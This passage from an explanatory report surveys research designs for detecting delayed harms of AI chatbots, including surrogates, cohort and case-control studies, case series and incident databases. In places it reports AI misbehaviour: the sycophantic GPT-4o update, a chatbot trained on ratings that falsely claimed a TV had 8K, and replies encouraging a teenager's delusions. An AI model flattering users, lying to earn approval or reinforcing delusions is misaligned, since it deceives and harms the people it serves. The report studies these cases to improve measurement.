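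They then used difference-in-differences. For example, if depression rose from 25% to 28% at colleges that had just received Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at colleges still waiting for it, the estimated effect would be 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. The actual estimate was a rise of 0.085 standard deviations in an index of poor mental health, which Braghieri and colleagues calculate is equivalent to a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect grew with the length of exposure, which they could follow for up to two and a half years.

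The main weakness is that Facebook didn't admit colleges in random order. More selective colleges got access earlier, and students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health. The method removes constant differences between colleges, but it assumes that mental health at early and late colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook. The researchers checked this in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time. A random order would have made the assumption much easier to defend.

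By the end of 2005 nearly every American college had access to Facebook, so almost none were left to serve as a comparison group. Researchers could still compare students who graduated in different years or from different colleges, because they had had access for different lengths of time while in college. Braghieri and colleagues cite a study by Luis Armona that used the same rollout to examine students' jobs and earnings more than a decade later.

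This would be harder to do for an AI system. A web archive can show when a college gained access to a website, but not which version of a model answered its students. Facebook also had few close substitutes in 2004, whereas pupils at a school still waiting for an AI tutor can open another chatbot at home.

### When can an early measure replace a late one?

Researchers who can't wait for a late outcome often use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for it. In cancer trials, for example, doctors may use tumour size in place of survival.

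A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which in its modern form is:

P(late outcome | surrogate, background traits, treatment) = P(late outcome | surrogate, background traits)

In words, once we know a person's surrogate and background traits, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their late outcome. All of the treatment's effect has to pass through the surrogate. Homework marks don't meet this condition in the tutoring case. They may predict exam results well among pupils who do their own work, but a pupil who got 80% with the assistant's help will probably do worse in the exam than one who got 80% alone.

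A single early measure rarely captures the whole effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with older data that include both the early measures S and the late outcome Y, and fit a model that predicts Y from S and background traits X:

surrogate index = E[ Y | S, X ]

They then use the model to predict the late outcome for each person in a new experiment, and compare the average prediction in the two groups. If the new experiment randomises people, this gives the true long-term effect, provided that Prentice's condition holds and the early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new.

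To test the method, Athey and colleagues used nine years of employment records from a 1980s job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, one of four sites, and tried to predict them with a model fitted to the other three. The programme had raised employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over the nine years. With the first year and a half of data, the index estimate was 6.1 points. The raw effect over the same period was 11.7 points, a much less accurate guide because the programme's early benefit faded. But with only three months of data, the index estimate was 1.1 points.

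Only the nine-year record shows that a year and a half was long enough and three months was too short. Nobody can test Prentice's condition without late outcomes. Athey and colleagues also show that if the treatment might affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the early indicators, and nobody can say how strongly, the early data can't rule out a long-term effect of any size. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in past studies. No surrogates for AI's late harms can be included yet, because nobody has the long-term results.

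#### The heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and many doctors expected them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) explains that the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress. So the drugs should have looked good if the beats had been a valid surrogate. According to NEJM Journal Watch, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989 because of the excess deaths.

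More early measures would not necessarily have helped. A summary from the Heart Rhythm Society, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reports that non-lethal events, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were equally common in the drug and placebo groups. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but they still discovered the harm by comparing deaths between the two groups.

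### How well do surrogates work at technology firms?

Online platforms have more experience than almost anyone in judging long-term effects from short experiments. Large ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over months or years. Sigerson and colleagues worked with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a product change rarely helps in the short run but hurts in the long run, or the reverse. The experts also thought published work exaggerates such reversals because they are interesting.

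The best published test comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines 200 experiments with 1,098 variants of the company's recommendation algorithms. Decisions based on 14 days of data would have matched those based on 63 days about 95% of the time. But the paper's figures imply that only about one variant in ten was good enough to launch, so even a rule of never launching anything would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time.

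Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day index, 79% also passed at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the variants that passed at 63 days. According to the paper, Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments. More experiments would not make up for a missed harm, because the company would release the harmful variant. It is reassuring that none of the variants chosen by the index were significantly worse at 63 days, but 63 days is short compared with the delays that matter for late harm.

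In the exceptions, early results were misleading. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches but gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches in the first week might have thought people liked the change. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are most common. Making a chatbot more flattering or less accurate would be such a change.

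There are three reasons to be careful about applying the general finding to harm. The platforms mostly measure activity, so a user who becomes dependent on a product looks like a success in both the short and the long run. They also stop experiments that are going badly, which leaves little evidence on whether surrogates can predict bad long-term results. Finally, a surrogate can stop predicting long-term results once a company optimizes for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people will open the app on day 7, but that may not make them more likely to stay.

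The workshop concluded that a surrogate can't replace a well-run long experiment. Even a few long experiments are valuable because they can show whether a surrogate works.

### The sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

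During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch because users had responded well.

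OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Approval was a poor surrogate here for the same reason that extra heartbeats were. People may generally give better ratings to answers that help them, but a model can also earn a good rating by agreeing with them. The A/B test could not correct the mistake because it relied on the same kind of approval as the training did. In the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots, most participants also preferred the sycophantic version.

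OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations. If the update had left the model's tone unchanged but slowly made people less willing to seek advice from friends, it would have passed the same tests, and no one would have had a reason to reverse it that weekend. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes should catch the kinds of bad behaviour people already know to look for. But the account doesn't mention any follow-up with users to see whether those few days had a lasting effect.

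### Can developers train on simulated hindsight?

Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem "alignment myopia". In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they argue that training on immediate ratings assumes that what people prefer now will also benefit them later. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then led to a gradual loss of expertise.

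Asking people later is one way to measure late harm, and *Position* proposes training on delayed outcomes such as regret or progress towards a person's goals. But the longer the wait, the harder it is to tell which of hundreds of answers affected the outcome, and the fewer people can still be asked. Training then tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications. In ordinary training, the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a cheap television has 8K. In RLHS, the customer gives the rating only after a second language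 model has simulated what happens after the purchase. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a lie no longer improves the rating.

Most of the training used simulated customers, but the researchers also tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
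|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that waiting briefly for the right information can make feedback much better. However, the researchers in this experiment already had the outcome in a table. The simulator had to reveal whether the television had 8K resolution, not predict how owning it would affect someone over two years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer causal chains may need more elaborate simulations.

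Related work on AI agents uses real outcomes instead. *RELACE* (2026) lets an agent finish a task, adds the final result to the description of each earlier step, and measures how much this raises or lowers the probability of the action the agent took. This helps identify which steps led to success or failure. The method doesn't help with a harm that appears two years after the task, because training can't use the outcome until it is known.

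#### Simulating a harm that nobody has seen

A simulator can predict a new harm if the harm follows from what people already know. Teachers know that pupils forget what they don't practise, so a simulation of a year with the tutoring assistant might well predict the bad test result. The company could run this simulation before the release, in time to add the unaided test to its plans.

The simulator can't produce a harm whose cause is missing from its model of the world. A simulation of DES based on what doctors knew in 1950 would almost certainly not have given any of the daughters a rare cancer 20 years later. After 10 million simulated daughters without a case, the rule of three would put the risk below 3 in 10 million. Simulating more daughters would have made the estimate more precise but no closer to the true risk, which was about 1 in 1,000.

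Training makes such gaps more dangerous. As Liang and colleagues argue, a chatbot has no incentive to deceive a simulator unaffected by its claims. But if the simulator leaves out a harm, training does not penalise behaviour that causes it, and will favour that behaviour whenever it brings a benefit the simulator counts. A developer who then used the same simulator to check the finished model would not detect the harm.

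Researchers could measure how often a simulator misses late harms by testing it on products whose harms took years to appear, giving it only what people knew at the time of release. Current language models' training data already covers the harms of drugs like DES and Vioxx, so a fair test would need either a model trained only on texts from before the harms were discovered or products whose late results nobody has published yet.

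## What can be learned from cohorts, case-control studies and records?

Researchers cannot randomise chatbot use that has already happened. To find out whether some people who have used chatbots since 2022 come to harm years later, they have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, using surveys, health records and companies' logs. Other differences between the two groups can distort the comparison, and so can the way researchers decide who was exposed.

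### Who counts as exposed?

Parikh and colleagues borrow the distinction between ambient and personal exposure from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the pollution in shared air and personal exposure is what one person breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is direct use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from systems that other people run, such as an algorithm that ranks a news feed or helps decide how long a patient waits in an emergency department. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have a lot of ambient exposure, so they are a fair comparison only for the effects of direct use.

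To study ambient exposure, researchers need to compare places or institutions, such as hospitals that introduced automated triage in different years. This is harder with AI than with smoke, which mostly affects people who live nearby, because one update to a widely used model can change the exposure of millions of people around the world at once.

Parikh and colleagues list five measures of personal exposure: people's access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. One pupil might spend an hour a day practising French with a chatbot, while another spends the same hour talking to an AI companion. Suppose companion use doubles the risk of depression, other uses have no effect, and 20% of users have a companion. A study that records only whether people use a chatbot will find a relative risk of 1.2.

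Company logs usually measure use more accurately than people remember it, but they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Suppose 10 in 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot and 10 in 1,000 light users develop depression in a year, compared with 5 in 1,000 similar non-users. Both groups of users may have twice the risk they would have had without the chatbot, but a company that compared only the two groups might conclude that it is harmless. Companies also lose track of people who quit, including those who quit because the product harmed them.

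Population surveys include non-users, who differ from users. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of people with at least a bachelor's degree. People with less education also tend to have worse health, so a crude comparison of users and non-users could make AI look good for health. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. A better study would recruit from the general population, ask permission to use people's logs and health records, and follow users and non-users in the same way.

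### A cohort study planned as a trial

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. Researchers can make such a plan more precise through target trial emulation, in which they describe the randomised trial that would answer the question and then imitate each part of it with observational data. In the table below, the age range, the 12 months of use, the outcome and the confounders (other factors that could explain a difference) come from Parikh and colleagues. The other details are one way to complete the plan.

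| Part of the design | Trial that nobody can run | Study of what teenagers actually do |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 13 to 17, no earlier depression diagnosis, no regular chatbot use in the past six months | The same, checked with questionnaires and app logs |
| Groups | Start daily chatbot use, or do not start | Teenagers who start, and similar ones who have not started by that date |
| Start of follow-up | Day of randomisation | Day the first teenager starts, and the same date for the comparison teenager |
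| Exposure | 12 months of use, with minutes, purpose and model version | The same, from logs and questionnaires |
| Lag | Leave out depression in the first six months, then repeat with no lag and with 12 months | The same |
| Outcome | A score of at least 11 on a standard depression questionnaire, or a clinical diagnosis, over three years | The same, measured on the same schedule in both groups |
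| Confounders | Randomisation balances them on average | Adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships |

The plan admits only teenagers who are about to start, because existing users are those who have tolerated the product so far. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how including existing users once made hormone therapy look protective. In an observational study, women already taking hormones had less heart disease than women who were not, but a later randomised trial found that the therapy raised the risk. Other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started therapy with women who did not, and found a similar increase. The year-long survey of Character.AI users has the same weakness as the original study.

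Researchers must also avoid using later information to decide which group someone belongs to. Suppose 1,000 teenagers start using a chatbot daily and 60 of them become depressed, compared with 40 of 1,000 similar teenagers who don't start. Of the 60, 30 stop using the chatbot when they become depressed. If the researchers define a daily user as someone who kept going for 12 months, they move those 30 into the comparison group. The rates become 30 in 970 (3.1%) for daily users and 70 in 1,030 (6.8%) for everyone else, so daily use seems to cut the risk by more than half when it actually raised it from 4% to 6%.

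In medicine, this error is called immortal time bias, because patients have to survive long enough to enter the treated group. Hansford and colleagues cite an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the bias produced a hazard ratio of 0.56, while an analysis designed like a trial gave 1.12. They also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias of this general kind.

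The simplest remedy is to compare teenagers who start with those who don't, whatever they do afterwards. To study a full year of daily use, researchers can copy each teenager's record into every group it fits at the start. They stop following a copy when the teenager's behaviour no longer fits its group, and give extra weight to similar teenagers who remain. The weights can correct only for recorded reasons for quitting, so some of the bias will remain if teenagers quit because of a low mood that nobody recorded.

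*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 observational studies with the medical trials they imitated. In 79% of the pairs, the results differed by no more than chance could explain. The correlation between the estimates was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the study imitated the trial closely.

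These figures are probably optimistic for chatbots. Agreement was worse when a treatment took time to have an effect, although only eight pairs involved such a delay and the evidence was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues also left out behavioural interventions because they are hard to standardise and measure. Every trial's result had also been published before researchers set out to reproduce it.

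### When vulnerable people seek the product out

Confounding is a particular problem in studies of chatbots because many people turn to them when they feel unwell. According to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), about 1 in 5 young people now ask chatbots for advice about their mental health, up from about 1 in 8 a year earlier.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Suppose vulnerable people are four times as likely as others to be depressed, and make up 36% of daily users but 20% of everyone else. Depression would then be 30% more common among daily users even if chatbots had no effect.

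*Reverse causation bias* describes a similar problem in drug research. A rare skin lymphoma can look like eczema for years, and in the meantime doctors may prescribe tacrolimus, an ointment for eczema that hasn't responded to other treatment. Patients who use the ointment are then more likely to be diagnosed with lymphoma later, even if the ointment is harmless.

As with the uranium miners, a lag can reduce this bias if it covers the time between the first symptoms and the diagnosis. *Association of lithium versus valproate initiation with all-cause mortality and incident dementia* used lags of 6, 12 and 24 months. But a lag also excludes harm that appears quickly. If a chatbot triggers a crisis in the most vulnerable users within weeks, an analysis that begins after six months will include only those who got through that period.

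The lithium study also compared people starting one drug with people starting another. Researchers could similarly compare teenagers who take a low mood to a chatbot with teenagers who take it to a helpline or a self-help app. Both groups were looking for help, so they should be more alike than users and non-users. But this comparison shows only which option is worse, and teenagers who prefer a chatbot may be lonelier than those willing to call a person.

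Negative controls can reveal some of the differences that remain. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure can't cause but that is affected by the same confounders. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes how older people who received a flu vaccine went to hospital less often than those who didn't. The difference was about the same before the flu season, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

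Next year's chatbot use can't cause this year's depression, so researchers could check whether teenagers who will start next year are already more depressed than those who won't. If they have 25% more depression, existing vulnerability could account for most of a 30% excess among current users. But Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that these checks can raise false alarms and miss real confounding. Finding no difference before use doesn't prove that the groups were alike, because some teenagers may start using a chatbot just as their mood begins to fall.

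### Starting from the people who were harmed

Depression is common enough for a cohort study. If a harm is rare, researchers would spend years collecting data mostly on people who stay well, and would learn little from them. A case-control study instead starts with people who have already suffered the harm.

Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of a psychiatric crisis that otherwise affects 1 person in 10,000, and 30% of people use it. A cohort study would have to follow about 1.5 million people to find 200 cases. A case-control study could identify 200 patients through hospitals and compare them with 800 people from the same population who have not had such a crisis.

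| | Used the chatbot | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | 92 | 108 |
| 800 controls | 240 | 560 |

odds ratio = (92 × 560) / (108 × 240) ≈ 2.0

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.7. When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so data on 1,000 people can give nearly the same estimate as data on 1.5 million. Researchers still have to wait for the harm to appear, but they can begin a case-control study once enough cases exist, without having enrolled anyone years earlier.

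The result depends heavily on the choice of controls, whose chatbot use should match that of the population that produced the cases. If the researchers recruited controls online, 40% of them might use the chatbot instead of 30%. The odds ratio would then fall to about 1.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.7, and the study would no longer clearly show the doubled risk.

Without controls, researchers can learn little about risk from even detailed cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from a survey about mental health harms linked to chatbots. In 32.4% of the reports, the person had an earlier mental illness. Among the 64 people whose length of use was recorded, the median was 12 months. The harm might develop slowly, or 12 months might be how long a typical user has had a chatbot. For comparison, researchers would need to ask similar people without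 delusions the same questions.

The other weak point is memory. *Maternal Medication Use and Childhood Cancer in Offspring* (Hjorth, Hemmingsen et al., 2021) reviewed 112 studies in a field that grew out of the discovery about DES. 72% were case-control studies, and 63% relied on mothers' memories of what they had taken. Parents of a sick child often try harder to remember. If 30% of both cases and controls used a chatbot, but a quarter of the users among the controls forget to mention it, the odds ratio will be about 1.5 even if the chatbot has no effect.

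Chat logs could solve much of this problem if someone has kept them and researchers can obtain them for controls as well as cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old with delusions and hallucinations whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and cold symptoms, and doctors investigated possible physical causes, so the logs show what she was exposed to but not what made her ill.

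Researchers must also choose which period of use to compare. For a harm with a suspected latency of a year, they could compare use 12 to 24 months before the first symptoms, then check other periods. Only 15% of the studies in the review by Hjorth and colleagues examined more than one period. In 19%, the only outcome was "any childhood cancer", which can hide a large effect on one type. If an exposure doubles the risk of a cancer that makes up 5% of all cases, the total rises by only 5%. A study that counts all "mental health crises" together could miss a rise in psychosis in the same way.

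Researchers could settle many of these choices in advance by planning a case-control study around a target trial. They would first define the eligible population, the start of follow-up and the exposure, then sample cases and controls from that population. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* notes that this approach has become popular for cohort studies but remains unusual for case-control studies.

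### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the harm, and compares different periods in each person's life. Researchers set a risk period after the exposure and treat the rest of the observation time as the control period:

relative incidence = (events in risk periods / events in control periods) × (control days / risk days)

Suppose researchers observe each person for 100 days, including a 10-day risk period after a burst of heavy chatbot use. If 20 crises fall in the risk periods and 90 in the remaining 90-day control periods, the relative incidence is (20/90) × (90/10) = 2. Stable traits, such as genes or a difficult childhood, cancel out because each person has them in both periods. This method is also useful when unexposed people are hard to find, as *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* notes.

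The calculation assumes that the harm doesn't affect later exposure. But doctors may postpone a child's vaccination after a convulsion, and parents may take away a teenager's phone after a crisis. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, calculate how this affects the result. In their example, the exposure has no effect, so the correct relative incidence is 1. A crisis in the 10 days before a planned exposure disrupts that exposure.

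| What happens to the exposure | Standard analysis | Analysis that sets aside the 10 days before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| It takes place later in the 100 days | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| It moves beyond the 100 days or never happens | 1.125 | 1.00 |

Setting those days aside therefore corrects the bias from cancelled exposures but introduces another if the exposure was only postponed. Researchers often don't know which happened, so Whitaker and colleagues recommend checking the result with and without those days. A longer observation period also helps. With 1,000 days instead of 100, the bias from these disruptions would be no more than about 1%.

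If people avoid the exposure for good after the harm, the bias can be much larger. In an Italian study of flu vaccination and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of muscle weakness, only one patient received the vaccine after falling ill. The standard analysis gave a relative incidence of 8.0 in the second week after vaccination, while a method designed for this situation gave 5.8. The same bias would arise if people gave up chatbots permanently after a psychotic episode.

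A delay between exposure and harm is an even bigger problem for these designs. Suppose people use a chatbot briefly and researchers observe them for the next 36 months, with the first month as the risk period. If the use doubles the risk in months 25 to 30, the extra harms fall in the control period, so the relative incidence drops to about 0.85 and the chatbot seems protective. Researchers could move the risk period if they knew the latency, but many people use chatbots continuously and so have no unexposed period afterwards. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* advises against these designs for long-term exposures and for harms that develop gradually. The designs also can't remove confounding from changes within a person, such as a mood that falls in the same month that chatbot use rises.

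### Bans, shutdowns and new versions

Sometimes an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, and researchers compared Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with programmers in other countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the Italians released software less often on the first two working days of the ban but quickly recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change.

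*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) repeats its analysis for the same weeks of 2022, when there was no ban, as a check. An apparent effect in that year would have suggested a cause other than the ban, such as a difference in holidays. The ban was long enough to reveal short-term dependence on ChatGPT but too short to reveal much about slow damage. Outages usually last only hours, so they reveal even less about it.

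In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when companies change or withdraw AI companions. They listed 30 such events and analysed 19, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Their model projects the trend from before each event and measures how far later posts depart from it. They used three other Reddit communities, including one about films, to help account for wider changes in mood.

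At an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds of stress by 6%. Suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, though its 95% interval included no change. This rise was larger when the event took away something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.

These results measure the distress of losing a companion, not any harm from having had one. They are also based on posts, so they could reflect upset people writing more rather than more people becoming upset. Do and colleagues included an event only if it had a documented negative reaction, unless users lost access to a companion altogether. This rule probably makes the average effect look larger. To study late harm, researchers would have to follow the same users for years after the change.

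In late November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 on that date with users who were just over, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to a rival service, and a user aged 17 years and 9 months regained access after three months. The comparison is therefore good for studying the effects of a few months without the chatbot, but much weaker for studying effects that take years of use to appear.

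Larger policies can allow groups to be compared for longer, but researchers still have to wait for delayed effects to appear. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* compares American states with and without school phone bans, using a survey of about 11,500 teenagers a year. In autumn 2025, 21 states enforced a ban, but the survey data end that year, so the paper describes its results as preliminary.

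### Changing models, spillover and universal use

Exposure to a chatbot is harder to date than a ban, because the model behind it may change several times between a person's first use and the harm. The best available remedy is to record the version and date of every session and treat each version as a separate exposure. A statistical model can pool information across similar versions so that each estimate doesn't rest on only a few cases.

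Even so, the effects of different versions may be impossible to separate. If a company moves everyone to a new version on the same day, two people who started and stopped together have used exactly the same versions, so researchers can compare versions only by studying people who joined or left at different times. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more during a break from AI in people with older ChatGPT accounts, but those people had both used ChatGPT for longer and used older models, and either could explain the result. Since chatbots adapt to each user, two people with the same version may still have very different conversations.

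Spillover from users to non-users can weaken these studies, just as it can weaken a holdout. Suppose 10% of pupils become depressed in schools where few use a chatbot. In schools where many use one, 15% of users and 12% of non-users become depressed, perhaps because friends spend less time together. Comparing users with non-users in the same school shows a difference of 3 percentage points, but the rate among users is 5 points higher than in the low-use schools. Comparing whole schools or towns would reveal the spillover, but those communities may differ in other ways, and effects can still spread between them because their members also meet online.

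Finally, unexposed people are becoming scarce. In the case-control example, 30% of controls had used the chatbot. If 95% had used it and users still had twice the risk, about 195 of the 200 cases and 760 of the 800 controls would be users. The odds ratio would again be about 2, but the confidence interval would run from 0.8 to 5.3, because the estimate would depend on only five unexposed cases. The few non-users would probably also be unusual in health, income or attitude to technology.

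Researchers can enrol people now, while many still use AI rarely, and keep following them. They can also compare different amounts and kinds of use, or children who get their first account at different ages. *Physical activity across mid-life and mortality outcomes in Australian women* compares women according to whether they met exercise recommendations over 15 years, which was possible because a long-running cohort had recorded their activity throughout. None of these comparisons will detect a harm that affects everyone equally. To detect one, researchers could only study trends over time or make comparisons with countries that adopted AI later, and in both cases much else would differ.

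### Matching the design to the harm

| Type of harm | Example | Most suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, acute, individual | A crisis within days of a burst of heavy use | Self-controlled case series | Early symptoms may have caused the heavy use |
| Rare, cumulative or late, individual | Psychosis after a year of use | Case-control study with logs from before the first symptoms | Finding controls from the same population |
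| Common, acute, individual | Lost sleep after a new version | Staggered release, or a comparison before and after the change | Other events at the same time |
| Common, cumulative, individual | Depression or weaker skills | Long-run holdout, or a cohort of new users planned as a target trial | Unmeasured vulnerability and dropout |
| Acute, societal | A surge of false reports during an election | Comparison of affected and unaffected regions before and after | Information spreads between regions |
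| Cumulative, societal | Fewer entry-level jobs | Comparison of regions or industries that adopted AI at different times | Few places stay unexposed for long |

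## What can incident reports and routine surveillance catch?

Cohort and case-control studies test for a harm that someone already suspects. Incident databases collect problems as people notice them, and routine surveillance checks health records at regular intervals, so both can raise suspicion of a new harm. Both work best for harms that follow soon after their cause.

### What the incident databases contain

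The two best-known public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in articles they happen to read, and on human editors, who decide what counts as an incident. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions.

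The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news service. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Some are duplicates. The monitor groups articles over only four days, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a new incident.

A harm has to pass six steps to enter such a database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit its definition of an incident. Because the chances of passing each step multiply, if a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance at each one, about 53% of such crashes will be in the database. If a slow harm has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% of cases will be, so it would have to be 34 times as common as the crashes to produce the same number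 of entries.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that news-based databases contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse ones. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. None of those people can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the system goes out of use before anyone describes the pattern. They infer this bias from how the databases work and from earlier research, since nobody has a full list of AI harms to compare the databases with.

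### Reports about medical devices

Medicine has had compulsory reporting for much longer. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, finds large gaps in these records. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026, but in a study that Price cites, five devices accounted for 98% of the AI-related reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports described the problem only as a "malfunction". Across all medical devices, almost a third of reports arrive late, most of them by more than half a year.

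Price also argues that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that people report them mainly when a particular patient is hurt and the link to AI is obvious. A tool that merely underperforms may never produce such a case. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes a widely used model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, it had flagged only 33% of the 2,552 stays in which a patient had sepsis, missing about 1,700. Doctors probably recognised many of those cases unaided. When they didn't, the patient's decline looked like ordinary sepsis, and nobody had a reason to blame software that had given no alert. The researchers found the failure only by comparing alerts with diagnoses across thousands of patients.

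### Would a reporting scheme for AI help?

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar scheme for AI in general. Developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms. The duty would start narrow because a broad one could swamp the agency with poor reports. Gailmard and colleagues also want legal protection for people who report, citing aviation, where pilots who report safety problems to a scheme run by NASA are shielded from penalties such as licence suspension.

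Such a scheme would give regulators information that companies now keep to themselves. But people file a report about AI only if they suspect that AI was involved. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 cases of depression a year, 2% of those people suspect the chatbot, and half of them report it. The agency receives 10 reports. A law that made everyone report their suspicions would raise the number to only 20. Those reports would also be mixed with reports from people who blame the chatbot for depression they would have had anyway. Reporting works much better for a harm as unusual as the cancer that DES caused, because a doctor who sees an unusual case looks for a cause.

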